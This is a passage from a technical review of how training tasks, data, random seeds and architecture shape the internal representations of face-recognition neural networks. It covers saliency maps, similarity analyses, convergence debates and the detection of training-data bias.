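Averaging the maps of many photographs gives one map for the whole model. Its main pattern was visible after 100 photographs and barely changed after 1,000. These were the results:

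| Task | Source of the labels | Accuracy | Most important regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names in the VGG-Face dataset | 98.95% on LFW | Triangle of eyes and nose |
| Sex | CelebA | 98.4% | Corners of the eyes |
| Age, 10 bands | DEX, an age estimation model | 61.7% | Many parts of the face |
| Head pose, 9 classes | A fitted 3D face model | 96.6% | Nose |
| Expression | A network trained on FER2013 | 69.0% | Between the eyebrows |

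The identity map had a similar pattern when the researchers used the similarity between two embeddings instead of the confidence in a name, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on which of these the network outputs.

Only the sex labels came with CelebA. John and colleagues generated the age, pose and expression labels with other models, so the three networks trained on those labels learned to reproduce the models' outputs, including their mistakes. The age network might depend on the whole face because it learned from labels generated by DEX, which does. The age network's 61.7% score also measures agreement with DEX rather than with people's real ages.

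Two tests provide reasonable evidence that the maps reflect what the networks learned. As the researchers randomised the weights of more and more layers, the map gradually lost its structure. Darkening the regions their maps highlighted also reduced the networks' confidence more than darkening the regions chosen by three other methods. The second test somewhat favours their method, which itself works by recording drops in confidence.

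#### Eye corners and make-up

The sex map surprised John and colleagues, who had expected the mouth, jaw and cheeks to matter most because facial hair and bone structure differ there. They suggest that the network used eye make-up as a cue, since many of the celebrities in CelebA wear a lot of it. To check this, they collected a few photographs of people with and without eye make-up. In every case, the network was less confident that a man was male when he wore make-up, and it sometimes changed its answer to female. It was also less confident that a woman was female when she wore none, but the drop was smaller.

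This supports their explanation, although a few photographs from the internet may also differ in lighting or pose. The result doesn't show that the jaw and cheeks are unimportant to the network. A 15-pixel patch leaves most of a beard visible, so confidence may hardly drop even if the network relies heavily on beards. The same patch hides a much larger share of the evidence at an eye corner. A larger patch made the map fuzzier without changing its general pattern, but the researchers show this for only one photograph, and even a large patch may not hide a whole beard.

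#### Where the evidence is and what the network encodes

A saliency map locates the evidence that affects one output, so it misses any information that a layer encodes but the output doesn't use. These networks are probably the ones that John, Dua and colleagues fine-tuned from VGG-Face in 2019, since their accuracies for sex, age and pose match to one decimal place. In that earlier work, for example, head pose was slightly easier to decode from the sex network than from VGG-Face itself, which a saliency map centred on the eye corners wouldn't show.

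Two networks could also have the same map if one uses the thickness of the eyebrows to classify sex and the other uses their position to classify expression.

The averaged age map could be spread out because the network combines many cues in each face, which is how John and colleagues interpret it. But the average would look much the same if the network depended on the eyes in one photograph and the hairline in another.

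The differences between the maps are still good evidence that fine-tuning for different tasks changed which parts of the face the outputs depend on. But we don't know how large a difference to expect by chance. The researchers plotted maps for three sex-classification models from other developers but didn't measure how closely those maps agreed.

### Generated faces with every label

It is hard to find a dataset of ordinary photographs with accurate labels for every task. Daube and colleagues avoided this by generating the faces. Their software, based on 3D scans of about 350 people, describes a face by its shape (the positions of 4,735 points) and its texture (the colours of the surface). Because the researchers chose the settings for every image, they knew exactly each face's identity, sex, age, ethnicity and expression, as well as the viewing angle and lighting.

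They created 2,004 identities, four of which were real colleagues of the people who later took part in the experiment. They rendered each identity in every combination of three ages, seven expressions, nine viewing angles and nine lighting directions, which gives about 3.4 million images. They rendered the whole set twice with slightly different versions of the software and used 80% of the images for training.

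This design removes a confound that affected Dhar and colleagues' results for age. Every person appears at all three ages equally often, so age gives no information about identity.

All five networks had the same ResNet encoder, followed by different output stages:

| Network | What it learned to output | Numbers in the layer compared |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | An embedding that is close for images of the same person | 64 |
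| Identity classifier | One of 2,004 names | 512 |
| Multi-task classifier | A name, plus sex, ethnicity, age, expression, viewing angle and lighting | 512 |
| Autoencoder | The same image it received | 512 |
| View-invariant autoencoder | The same face seen from the front | 512 |

The identity classifier and the multi-task classifier are the best-matched pair. They had the same images, encoder, layer size and learning-rate schedule, and differed only in the multi-task classifier's extra labels and the output layers those labels required. The triplet network is harder to compare with the others because its layer had an eighth as many numbers, which could limit what a readout recovers from it regardless of the training objective.

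#### Predicting how people judge similarity

Daube and colleagues compared the networks indirectly, by testing how well a layer from each one could predict human judgements. Fourteen people saw six random faces at a time, chose the one that most resembled a particular colleague and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. Each person did this 1,800 times for each of four colleagues. The researchers then fitted a linear readout to predict each person's ratings from a network's responses and tested it on ratings left out of the fitting.

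Accuracy here is the mutual information between the predicted and actual ratings. The view-invariant autoencoder was the most accurate network, closely followed by the ordinary autoencoder. Both did about as well as a readout given the true shape of each face. In a Bayesian comparison, the probability of beating that readout was about 75% for the view-invariant autoencoder and 65% for the ordinary one, and neither is strong evidence of a difference. For the other three networks, the probability was zero to the precision reported.

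Among those three, the multi-task classifier came closest to the autoencoders. Its comparison with the identity classifier is probably the cleanest evidence in these studies that changing only the task affects what can be recovered from a face network. The extra tasks helped even though the faces were all frontal and had the same sex, age and ethnicity as the colleague in question, so information about these properties could not improve the readout.

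Daube and colleagues suggest that a network can tell people apart using a few isolated features, so training on identity alone doesn't force it to represent the whole face. Consistent with this, when they tried to recover the 3D position of every point on the face from a layer of each network, the error was largest for the triplet network, smaller for the two classifiers and smallest for the two autoencoders.

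The researchers also tested a simple baseline, applying principal component analysis to the raw pixels and keeping 512 numbers per image. Facial shape was about as easy to recover from these numbers as from the autoencoders, and easier than from a network trained on names. Learning names apparently made some of the shape information harder to recover, much as learning identity made head pose harder to recover from the top of the ResNet-101.

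#### Equal predictions from different features

The pixel baseline also predicted the human ratings nearly as well as the autoencoders did. Daube and colleagues ran several tests of whether its predictions relied on the same facial features, and the results conflicted.

They first examined how each part of the face affected the predictions. On this measure, predictions from the pixels and from the autoencoders seemed to rely on very similar shape features. In general, the better a network predicted the ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with those made from the true shape of the face.

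Next, the researchers reconstructed the face that each system rated most similar to a given colleague. They regressed every point of the face on the ratings and exaggerated the result until the rating peaked. The view-invariant autoencoder's reconstructions were closest to those from the human ratings. The pixel baseline's reconstructions had larger errors than any network's.

The last test used new kinds of image. Twelve other people tried to identify the colleagues in faces turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex. The researchers compared their answers with the answers that each readout would give. The pixel baseline failed to match people on the turned faces, while the autoencoders did much better, especially the view-invariant one. (On the aged faces, the pixel baseline was slightly closer to people than the view-invariant autoencoder was.)

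So two systems can make equally accurate predictions about one set of faces while relying on features that behave differently on another set. This difference couldn't show up on frontal faces, because there a pixel's position is a good guide to the shape of the face.

The features identified in these tests depend on both the network and a readout fitted to human ratings. The tests therefore show which features can predict a person's judgements, but not which ones the identity classifier uses to identify a face.

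These generated faces would also suit a more direct test, with separate networks trained for identity, age and sex, because every image already has all three labels. Daube and colleagues trained all their networks on either identity or reconstruction. John and colleagues did train separate age and sex networks on the same photographs, but both began as identity networks.

### The same images with coarser labels

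Gupta and Dobs changed the labels in a different way. They took photographs of 1,714 people from VGGFace2 and 423 kinds of object from ImageNet. One VGG16 network learned to name every person and every kind of object. A second trained on the same photographs but with a single "face" label for all the people. A third learned to name the people but had a single "object" label for all the objects. A fourth trained only on the objects and a fifth only on the faces.

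The useful comparison is between the three networks trained on the same photographs. If the images alone determined what a network learns, these three would have similar representations.

The researchers studied pareidolia, the experience of seeing a face in an object such as a pepper or a coffee cup. They tested the networks on 32 photographs of real faces, 32 of objects that look like faces and 32 of similar objects that don't. None of the networks had trained on pareidolia images. The researchers also had another group's recordings of 22 people's brain responses to the same 96 photographs. Those recordings were made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity.

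#### Which images are alike

Gupta and Dobs used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with the brain recordings. They also measured how strongly each layer separated real faces from face-like objects and other objects. To do so, they correlated the layer's table of dissimilarities with an idealised table in which face-like objects are the same as other objects and different from real faces. They controlled for the opposite hypothesis, that face-like objects are the same as real faces.

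| Labels for faces | Labels for objects | Highest correlation with MEG | Strongest separation of real faces | Share of eye area that counts towards "face" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,714 names | 423 categories | 0.13 | 0.36 | 72% |
| One "face" label | 423 categories | 0.13 | 0.32 | 52% |
| 1,714 names | One "object" label | 0.07 | 0.55 | 48% |
| None | 423 categories | 0.14 | 0.43 | 42% |
| 1,714 names | None | 0.08 | 0.58 | 46% |

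The first three rows involve the same photographs. Replacing the 423 object categories with a single label lowered the correlation with the brain recordings from 0.13 to 0.07 and made real faces stand apart much more strongly. The result was close to that of the network never trained on the object photographs (0.08). Training on object photographs therefore made little difference to these measures unless the network was also trained to distinguish the objects.

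Replacing the names of the faces with a single label didn't change the correlation with the brain recordings, although Gupta and Dobs had expected training on both names and objects to give the closest match. But the names did affect how the network represented face-like objects. When it was trained with names for the faces and categories for the objects, it represented face-like objects as more similar to other objects than to real faces from its fifth layer onwards. When it was trained with a single face label, face-like objects kept a clear similarity to real faces in every layer except the last.

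In the brain recordings, the similarity between face-like objects and real faces peaked 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared, with a correlation of 0.08. The similarity between face-like objects and other objects was stronger overall and peaked at 255 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.20. Only the network trained on both names and categories had both similarities increasing from the early layers on, with the similarity to objects higher throughout. In that respect it resembled the brain more than the other networks did, but its two similarities peaked at nearly the same depth, while the brain's peaked at different times.

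The similarity between face-like objects and real faces shrank in the networks when the researchers equalised properties such as brightness across the images, so some of it may have little to do with faces. All the correlations with the brain recordings are also low, so even the best match of the five networks explains only a small part of the recordings.

#### The eyes in a pepper

The last column of the table comes from an occlusion test like the one used to make the saliency maps. Gupta and Dobs covered different parts of the face-like objects and recorded whether this made the network less likely to classify the object as a face. They then calculated the share of the "eye" area where covering it made that classification less likely. If the direction of the effect were random, the share would be about 50%.

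Only the network trained on both names and categories was well above that level, at 72%. The mouth was important in more of the networks, with a share between 63% and 67% in all except the one trained only on faces, where it was 49%. Earlier behavioural research suggested that people rely most on the eyes when they see faces in objects. Gupta and Dobs conclude that this kind of human-like behaviour requires training on both tasks. Their comparison with people uses that earlier research, as they collected no new human judgements.

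The test has two limitations. None of the original networks classified images simply as "face" or "object", so the researchers gave each one a new output layer and retrained its fully connected layers on 1,000 faces and 1,000 objects. The results therefore reflect both the original convolutional layers and the newly trained layers above them. The share also counts every position with an effect in the right direction, however small.

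The amount of detail in the labels is a confound here too, since 423 categories carry much more information than a single "object" label. Training a network on 423 arbitrary groups of the object photographs would help show how much of the effect comes from that detail.

### Does one network keep two tasks apart?

Another way to study the effect of a task is to train one network on two tasks and see whether both tasks use the same units. The tasks then share an architecture, starting point and training run. The network that Gupta and Dobs trained on both names and object categories came from a series of such experiments.

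The series began with Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019), in *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*. They trained two VGG16 networks from random weights, one to name 1,000 people and the other to recognise 600 kinds of object. Each network had 300,000 training photographs, but of different things, so the images changed along with the task. They then trained a classifier on the second-to-last layer of each network to tell apart ten new people or ten new kinds of object:

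| Network | New faces (chance 10%) | New objects (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on faces | 100% | 50% |
| Trained on objects | 65% | 88% |

Each network's features performed above chance on the other task, but much worse than the features of the network trained for it. This suggests that a network trained on both tasks would perform worse if the tasks shared layers. To test this, Dobs and colleagues trained seven more networks on both tasks together. These networks split into a face branch and an object branch at different depths, from early in the network to just before the output.

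Sharing layers between the two tasks reduced accuracy only slightly. The network that shared everything up to its last layer identified 94.0% of faces correctly, compared with 94.6% for the separate face network. For objects, the figures were 55.4% and 57.2%.

This result has two possible explanations. The shared layers may have learned features that work for both tasks, or some of their units may have specialised in faces and others in objects. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, since either kind of network would do well on both tasks.

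Removing units from a network trained on both face and object recognition can test whether the two tasks share features. If they do, removing the units that matter most for faces should also damage object recognition. If the network uses separate units for each task, removing those units should mainly damage face recognition, and removing the units that matter most for objects should mainly damage object recognition. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, concluded that the jointly trained network had developed this separation, although nothing in its design required it. They also found a similar separation, to varying degrees, for other visual categories.

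Readouts alone might have suggested otherwise, since features learned only for objects worked well above chance on new faces.

But the removal test doesn't show whether a network would also separate two tasks that involve the same faces. In these experiments, every face photograph had a face label and every object photograph had an object label, so the units may have specialised because faces and objects look different, regardless of the task. A removal test on the network with a single "face" label would help distinguish the effect of appearance from that of the task, because that network was trained on the same photographs but not to tell people apart. If its units were divided just as sharply, the difference in appearance would be enough to explain the separation.

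Two face tasks would probably share more. Identity and age both depend on the eyes, skin and outline of the same face, and the early layers have to process all of these for either task. The network that Tazi and colleagues trained jointly on identity and expression relied on partly different regions of the face for each output, but a region can contain evidence for both. Removing units from a network that outputs both the name and the age of every face would test directly whether the two tasks use different units.

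## How much of the difference comes from the task rather than from data, architecture or chance?

The networks trained on the same images still differed when their tasks differed. But a difference between an age network and an identity network only counts as a task effect if it is larger than the difference between two networks trained for the same task. Researchers have measured several of the other possible causes separately, mostly in networks trained on objects rather than faces, and found that they can produce large differences without a change of task. When two networks differ only in their random seed, the distances between images in one network's late layers can share less than half their variance with the distances in the other's.

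### Two seeds of one recipe

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten networks from each of three recipes. The ten differed only in their random starting weights and even saw the training images in the same order. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to compare all 45 pairs of networks on 1,000 new photographs from ten categories. They report the squared correlation, which is the share of variance that two networks' tables of dissimilarities have in common. The last column converts this to an ordinary correlation, for comparison with other studies:

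| Recipe | Training images | Layer | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) | Last | 44% | About 0.66 |
| All-CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | Lowest value of any layer | 71% | About 0.84 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | First fully connected | 62% | About 0.79 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | Second-to-last | 84% | About 0.92 |

These differences arose even though all ten All-CNN-C networks had similar accuracy, classifying between 84.4% and 85.9% of photographs correctly. Their representations were nearly the same in the first layer and became less similar with depth. Schwartz found that the similarity between identity and expression networks also declined with depth, but this is evidence of a task effect only if the decline is steeper than between networks trained from different seeds.

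Mehrer and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from the same seed on separate halves of the photographs, with the same ten categories in each half. Using different photographs reduced the networks' similarity about as much as changing the random seed did. CelebA and FER2013 differ far more than two halves of one dataset, so training on one rather than the other could have a much larger effect.

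The networks differed mostly in how they arranged photographs within a category. When the researchers averaged the responses to each category and compared only the averages, the shared variance in the last layer of All-CNN-C rose from 44% to 88%. Learning to classify seems to fix how the categories lie relative to one another but leaves each photograph's place within its category fairly free. If this carries over to faces, two networks trained to classify sex should differ a lot, because having only two categories leaves most of the arrangement to chance. Two networks trained to recognize identity should differ less, because they have thousands of categories. The seed baseline may therefore differ between tasks.

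The size of the seed effect also depends on the distance measure and the training method. The same All-CNN-C networks shared 44% of the variance with correlation distance and 74% with Euclidean distance. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the 44% to 65% at its best setting. Task and seed effects therefore can't be compared unless they are measured with the same kind of distance.

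Networks trained from different seeds may differ less in the information a later layer can use. Researchers test this by stitching, or joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible. In one such study, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a single affine layer (weighted sums plus constants) could closely match networks that differed only in their starting weights. This is consistent with the results of Mehrer and colleagues, because an affine layer can undo the kind of stretching that separated networks A and C in the toy example.

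### What is there before training?

Some features that look learned are already present in a network with random weights. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, examined 100 untrained AlexNets and found an average of 250 face-selective units in the last convolutional layer. That is about 0.6% of the layer's 43,264 units, counting every position in every channel as a unit. But if no unit distinguished faces from other objects, fewer than 50 would pass their threshold by chance.

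The units responded to more than eyes or skin texture. They responded no more strongly to faces with scrambled parts than to other objects. In sets of photographs that the researchers hadn't used to find the units, they still responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. A simple classifier that used only the face-selective units detected faces about as well as one that used the whole layer.

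The untrained networks had units selective not only for faces but also for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including gazanias, a kind of flower. Categories whose images clustered more tightly in the layer tended to have more selective units. Baek and colleagues suggest that these objects have a simple configuration.

Training then changed the face-selective units in different ways:

| Training images | Selectivity for faces, compared with untrained networks |
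|---|---|
| 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces | Weaker |
| Ordinary ImageNet, which shows faces but has no face category | Weaker |
| ImageNet with added face photographs | Stronger, in fewer units |

The second row suggests that exposure to faces isn't enough to sharpen these units if the task doesn't require recognising faces. The comparison with the third row isn't clean, though, because the added photographs also increased the number of faces.

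A unit that prefers faces is therefore weak evidence that the network was trained on faces. Some of the labels in the six-model dissection may also be weak evidence of training, since that study had no untrained baseline. But Baek and colleagues compared faces with hands, horns, flowers and chairs, and telling a face from a chair is much easier than telling women from men. Schwartz and colleagues found that untrained DenseNets were barely above chance at recognizing expressions, so random weights alone are not enough for every task.

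Comparisons of whole layers need an untrained baseline too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of language models, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, so a score of 0.6 is not by itself evidence of shared learning. Similarly, Mehrer and colleagues found that their networks agreed most after the first pass through the data and less as accuracy improved. But they cite Kornblith and colleagues as finding that trained image networks were more alike than random ones. Training doesn't seem to change similarity in a consistent direction, so the baseline has to use the same architecture and the same measure.

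### What does earlier training leave behind?

In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) kept the final task fixed and varied the starting weights. They adapted two trained networks to classify sex: VGG-Face, which had learned to identify people, and AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 object categories. They adapted both using the same 21,458 photographs of 52 people.

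To find out what each network looked for, the researchers used reverse correlation:

1. Take a face halfway between the average man and the average woman.
2. Add 20,000 different patterns of random noise to it, and record whether the network classifies each result as male or female.
3. Average the noise from the "male" trials and from the "female" trials, and subtract one average from the other.

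The result is a template of the light and dark areas that shift the decision toward one answer or the other. Sixteen people each did the same task with 1,000 noisy faces, which gave a human template for comparison.

| | VGG-Face | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier task | Identity | Object categories |
| Accuracy on sex | 98.6% | 89.3% |
| Correlation with the human template | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| The same, coarsest patterns only | 0.87 | −0.28 |
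| The same, finest patterns only | 0.11 | 0.03 |

VGG-Face's template resembled the human one, mainly in its coarse patterns, and AlexNet's didn't. The two networks also differ in architecture, so Song and colleagues repeated the test with VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face but was trained on objects. Its template was also very different from the human one, so architecture is unlikely to explain the difference between VGG-Face and AlexNet.

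That leaves the earlier training, which includes both a task and a set of images. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the task of identifying individuals, noting that AlexNet's training images also included many faces. But VGG-Face was trained on over two million photographs of faces, whereas faces appeared only incidentally in AlexNet's photographs of other things. Training a network on VGG-Face's photographs with less detailed labels, like the single "face" label that Gupta and Dobs used, would help separate the effect of the task from that of the images.

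AlexNet's template is also a poor guide to how the network classifies faces. The researchers used each template as a simple classifier on 26,902 real faces and measured how many standard deviations apart it placed women and men. The distance was 1.62 for VGG-Face's template, 1.58 for the human one and −0.35 for AlexNet's, which ranked the sexes slightly the wrong way round. AlexNet couldn't have classified 89.3% of faces correctly by relying on this template, so it must use something the template misses, perhaps combinations of pixels that disappear in an average. The study therefore shows that the two networks respond differently to noise on one face. Its conclusion that AlexNet relied on a completely different representation is harder to defend, because we can't tell from the template what AlexNet relied on.

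Even with this caveat, the last task a network learned doesn't fully determine how it makes its decisions. Its starting weights don't either, since John and colleagues' four fine-tuned networks started with the same weights but had different saliency maps.

### How much does the objective matter?

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 general-purpose vision models on 23 datasets. They sorted the models into three groups by what they call the training objective, although the groups differ in task as well as in loss function:

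- 30 supervised models, which had learned to name categories.
- 20 self-supervised models, for which the images themselves provided the targets, for example by hiding part of a picture and asking for the missing part.
- 14 image-text models, which had learned to match pictures with captions.

For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models. They then tested whether the pattern carried over to other images. For example, if models 1 and 2 are more alike than models 1 and 3 on photographs of flowers, are they also more alike on satellite images? They measured this consistency by correlating the CKA scores from two datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756 across all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

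Consistency was highest among the self-supervised models and lowest between image-text and supervised models. Architecture made little difference, and model size made less difference than the objective. The paper shows the typical value for each group only in a plot, so the order of the groups is clearer than the size of the gaps. The order also held in a smaller comparison that used the same two architectures for all three objectives.

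Ciernik and colleagues found that image-text models were the most alike on individual datasets. Self-supervised models were less alike, but the similarities between them were more stable across datasets. The objective therefore affects how far anyone can generalise from a comparison on one set of images, but the results don't show that models with the same objective always have similar representations.

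Models with different objectives also often differed in their training data. For example, none of the image-text models had trained on ImageNet, and all the models trained on its largest version were supervised. To examine data separately, the researchers compared versions of four architectures trained on ImageNet with versions trained on Places365, a set of scene images. The Places365 models were more consistent with one another than the ImageNet models were, so the subject of the training images matters even when the objective stays the same.

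Zhou and colleagues had already found that the training task affects single units. When they dissected AlexNets trained on various self-supervised tasks, the networks had many units for textures but few for objects, whereas networks trained to name objects or scenes had many object units. A network trained to add colour to greyscale pictures had almost no units for colours, which makes sense because it never received colours as input. As in this case, it can be hard to change a task without also changing the images.

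Both studies compare broad kinds of training, which is their main limitation for face models. An age classifier and a sex classifier would both fall in the supervised group. A large difference between models trained to name categories and models trained to match captions is therefore weak evidence of how much models would differ if they were trained on two sets of labels for the same faces.

### Do capable models converge whatever their task?

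*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when they have different objectives and training data, or when one processes images and another text. The hypothesis suggests that differences between tasks matter less as models improve.

For their main evidence on images, they measured how well each of 78 vision models adapted to a varied set of visual tasks, and how similar the models were by mutual nearest neighbours. To compare two models, this measure takes the $k$ photographs that each model places closest to a given photograph and calculates the fraction that the two sets share, averaged over all photographs. Models that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common. In a separate comparison, language models received captions and vision models received the matching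 pictures. Better language models also had more neighbours in common with the vision models.

Huh and colleagues explain this partly by the number of tasks. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are also more likely to find one of the remaining solutions.

At least 60 of the 78 models were trained with contrastive objectives, which pull related images together and push others apart, much as the triplet loss does. The trend is therefore weaker evidence about models trained with different objectives than the number of models suggests. However, later work has found the same pattern. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models with higher accuracy on ImageNet are more similar to one another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear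 Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but reports no agreement on what the models are converging to.

#### Criticisms and replies

One criticism, from Ciernik and colleagues, is that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the dataset used to test it. They found many pairs of models that were both accurate on ImageNet but had dissimilar representations. On single-subject datasets, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. A set of faces also has a single subject, so accurate models may represent faces more similarly than they would a mixture of images.

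Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can score as more similar for purely statistical reasons. One is width. Suppose two layers each have $d$ units that vary independently, and the layers have nothing to do with each other. With $n$ photographs, their linear CKA is still approximately

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 512 units, the baseline score is 0.34 for 1,000 photographs and 0.05 for 10,000. Correlations between units in real layers reduce this baseline, but it is still higher for wide layers. Nearest-neighbour scores have a much lower baseline of $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width.

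The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. A deeper model has more layers to compare, so it is more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the photographs in one of the two tables, so that the rows no longer match, and recomputing the score many times. The original score counts only if it exceeds most of the shuffled ones. If the reported result is a maximum over layers, they also take the maximum in each shuffle. After this correction, the convergence measured by CKA and similar global scores largely disappeared. Neighbouring items still matched across models, but the distances between them did not.

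Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, which would leave global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare, as well as in scale. Comparing two face networks of the same width and depth doesn't require settling this dispute, because the seed baseline then contains the same inflation.

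*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It suggests that a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis may require analysing what representations do in a task. *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the remaining similarity between its trained language models to their shared architecture and data statistics.

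### What would convergence predict for narrow face tasks?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis gives little reason to expect a sex network and an expression network to match. Its central argument depends on models having to solve many tasks, and sorting faces into two groups rules out very few representations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that specialist systems may be an exception, because they don't need a general picture of the world. In their data, CLIP models matched language models particularly well, but the match weakened after further training on ImageNet classification, a narrower task.

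The hypothesis predicts that face networks should become more alike as they take on more tasks. If someone split a long list of face tasks in two and trained one network on each half, the two networks should resemble each other more than a pair trained on one task each. Harder tasks should also lead to more agreement. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) predicts strong agreement between minimal solutions to hard tasks, and identifying thousands of people is harder than classifying sex. Its review of vision networks also finds that the early layers of networks trained on similar hard tasks tend to match, so face networks are most likely to agree in their early layers.

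For some pairs of face tasks, the networks' representations should differ more as the networks get better at their tasks, at least near the output. A good identity network places a photograph closest to other photographs of the same person at any angle, while a good head pose network places it closest to photographs of anyone at the same angle. As both networks improve, the photograph's nearest neighbours in one should overlap less with those in the other. A network trained on both tasks would have to keep both kinds of information, which is the situation the hypothesis describes.

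### A grid that separates the causes

The comparison outlined at the start measures the task's effect against that of chance. With a second dataset, researchers can also measure the task's effect against that of the data. Suppose datasets A and B are the same size and have a name and an age for every photograph. Researchers train five identity networks and five age networks on each dataset, all with the same architecture. They then compute how similar the same layer is in every pair of the 20 networks, using photographs from neither dataset.

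**The scores below are invented.** Each is an average over pairs of networks. On the diagonal, the networks in each pair share a training recipe and differ only in their random seed.

| | Identity, A | Identity, B | Age, A | Age, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Identity, B | | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Age, A | | | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Age, B | | | | 0.68 |

The identity and age networks trained on dataset A have a similarity of 0.58, which is 0.42 short of a perfect match. It would be wrong to attribute all of this to the task. Two identity networks trained on A only reach 0.80, and two age networks only reach 0.70. The average of these, 0.75, is the seed baseline for the comparison, so the effect of the task is

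$$\frac{0.80+0.70}{2} - 0.58 = 0.17$$

The same subtraction gives the other effects:

| What changes | Seed baseline | Similarity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, on dataset A | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Task, on dataset B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Dataset, for identity | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Dataset, for age | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Both: identity on A, age on B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Both: identity on B, age on A | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

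In this example, changing the task lowers the average similarity by 0.15, and changing the dataset lowers it by 0.07. Changing both lowers it by 0.21, close to the sum of the two effects, 0.22. If the combined effect were much larger than the sum, the effect of the task would depend on which dataset the networks were trained on.

Someone who downloads one identity network trained on A and one age network trained on B and compares them gets a single score of around 0.52. They can't tell from that score how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from each cause, which in the grid is more than half from seeds and the rest from a mixture of task and data.

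The number of seeds limits how confident the researchers can be. With five seeds per task, the 25 cross-task pairs on one dataset aren't independent, because each network appears in five of them. A safer test is to shuffle the task labels among the ten networks and count how often a random split into two groups of five gives an effect at least as large as the real one. There are 126 such splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three seeds per task there are only ten splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so even a very large task effect on one dataset couldn't reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

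Whether the task or the data has the larger effect also depends on which tasks and datasets the researchers choose. If B were another random sample of the photographs in A, the data effect would probably be small. If A contained studio portraits and B contained frames from security cameras, the data effect might exceed the task effect. Replacing age with expression would also change the task effect. Effects of 0.15 for the task and 0.07 for the data would therefore apply only to these two tasks and two datasets, and researchers would need to test more of each to say which usually matters more.

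## Can flaws in the training data be read from a face model's internals?

A face model's internals depend on its training photographs as well as its task, so an auditor might be able to find flaws in the photographs by examining the trained network. In controlled experiments, researchers have trained face models on deliberately skewed data and then found the skew in the units or the weights. The clearest results come from extreme skews, and often from comparisons with a network trained on balanced data, which an auditor may not have.

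### A smile classifier whose units matched one sex

In the six-model dissection, Teotia and colleagues found that most units of the smile model matched one sex. Most units also favoured "no beard" and "rosy cheeks", which fit women better than men. Recognising a smile doesn't require information about sex, so they checked the training photographs and found that 60% of the people in the smiling class were women. They suggest that the network used this imbalance to learn faster.

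That could be true, but they didn't train a smile model on balanced photographs, so we don't know how many units would have passed the low threshold for a sex label even without the imbalance.

The proportion of women in the non-smiling class also matters, but the paper doesn't report it. Suppose the two classes were the same size. If the non-smiling class was 40% female, guessing that every woman is smiling and every man isn't would be right 60% of the time. If it was half female, the guess would be right 55% of the time. If it was 60% female, like the smiling class, a person's sex would have given the network no information about whether they were smiling.

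The photographs used to label the units could also have produced the result. CelebA supplied the smile model's training photographs and was one of three sources for the Face Dictionary. Teotia and colleagues made sure that the training set and the dictionary shared no photographs, but women may still smile more often than men in the dictionary. Suppose 60% of its women smile and 40% of its men do. A unit that responds only to smiles would then respond more strongly to the woman in about 60% of random pairs of a woman and a man, counting ties as half. By the rough calculation given earlier for global labels, that is just enough for the unit to be labeled "female". Dissecting a balanced smile model with the same dictionary would test this, because the female labels would remain if the dictionary caused them.

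An earlier study of a network that predicts age has better evidence that a skew affected the model. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) found that the network's features clearly separated men from women, which they attributed to biased training data. That separation alone is weak evidence, since beards and make-up are clues to age as well as sex. But the network's predicted ages also differed between the sexes in a way that matched the bias in the training data, so the flaw had affected the output. When they trained a version whose features no longer separated the sexes, its predicted ages were more alike for men and women, and its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each was only slightly lower, falling from 78.9% to 78.1%.

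### Tying glasses to sex

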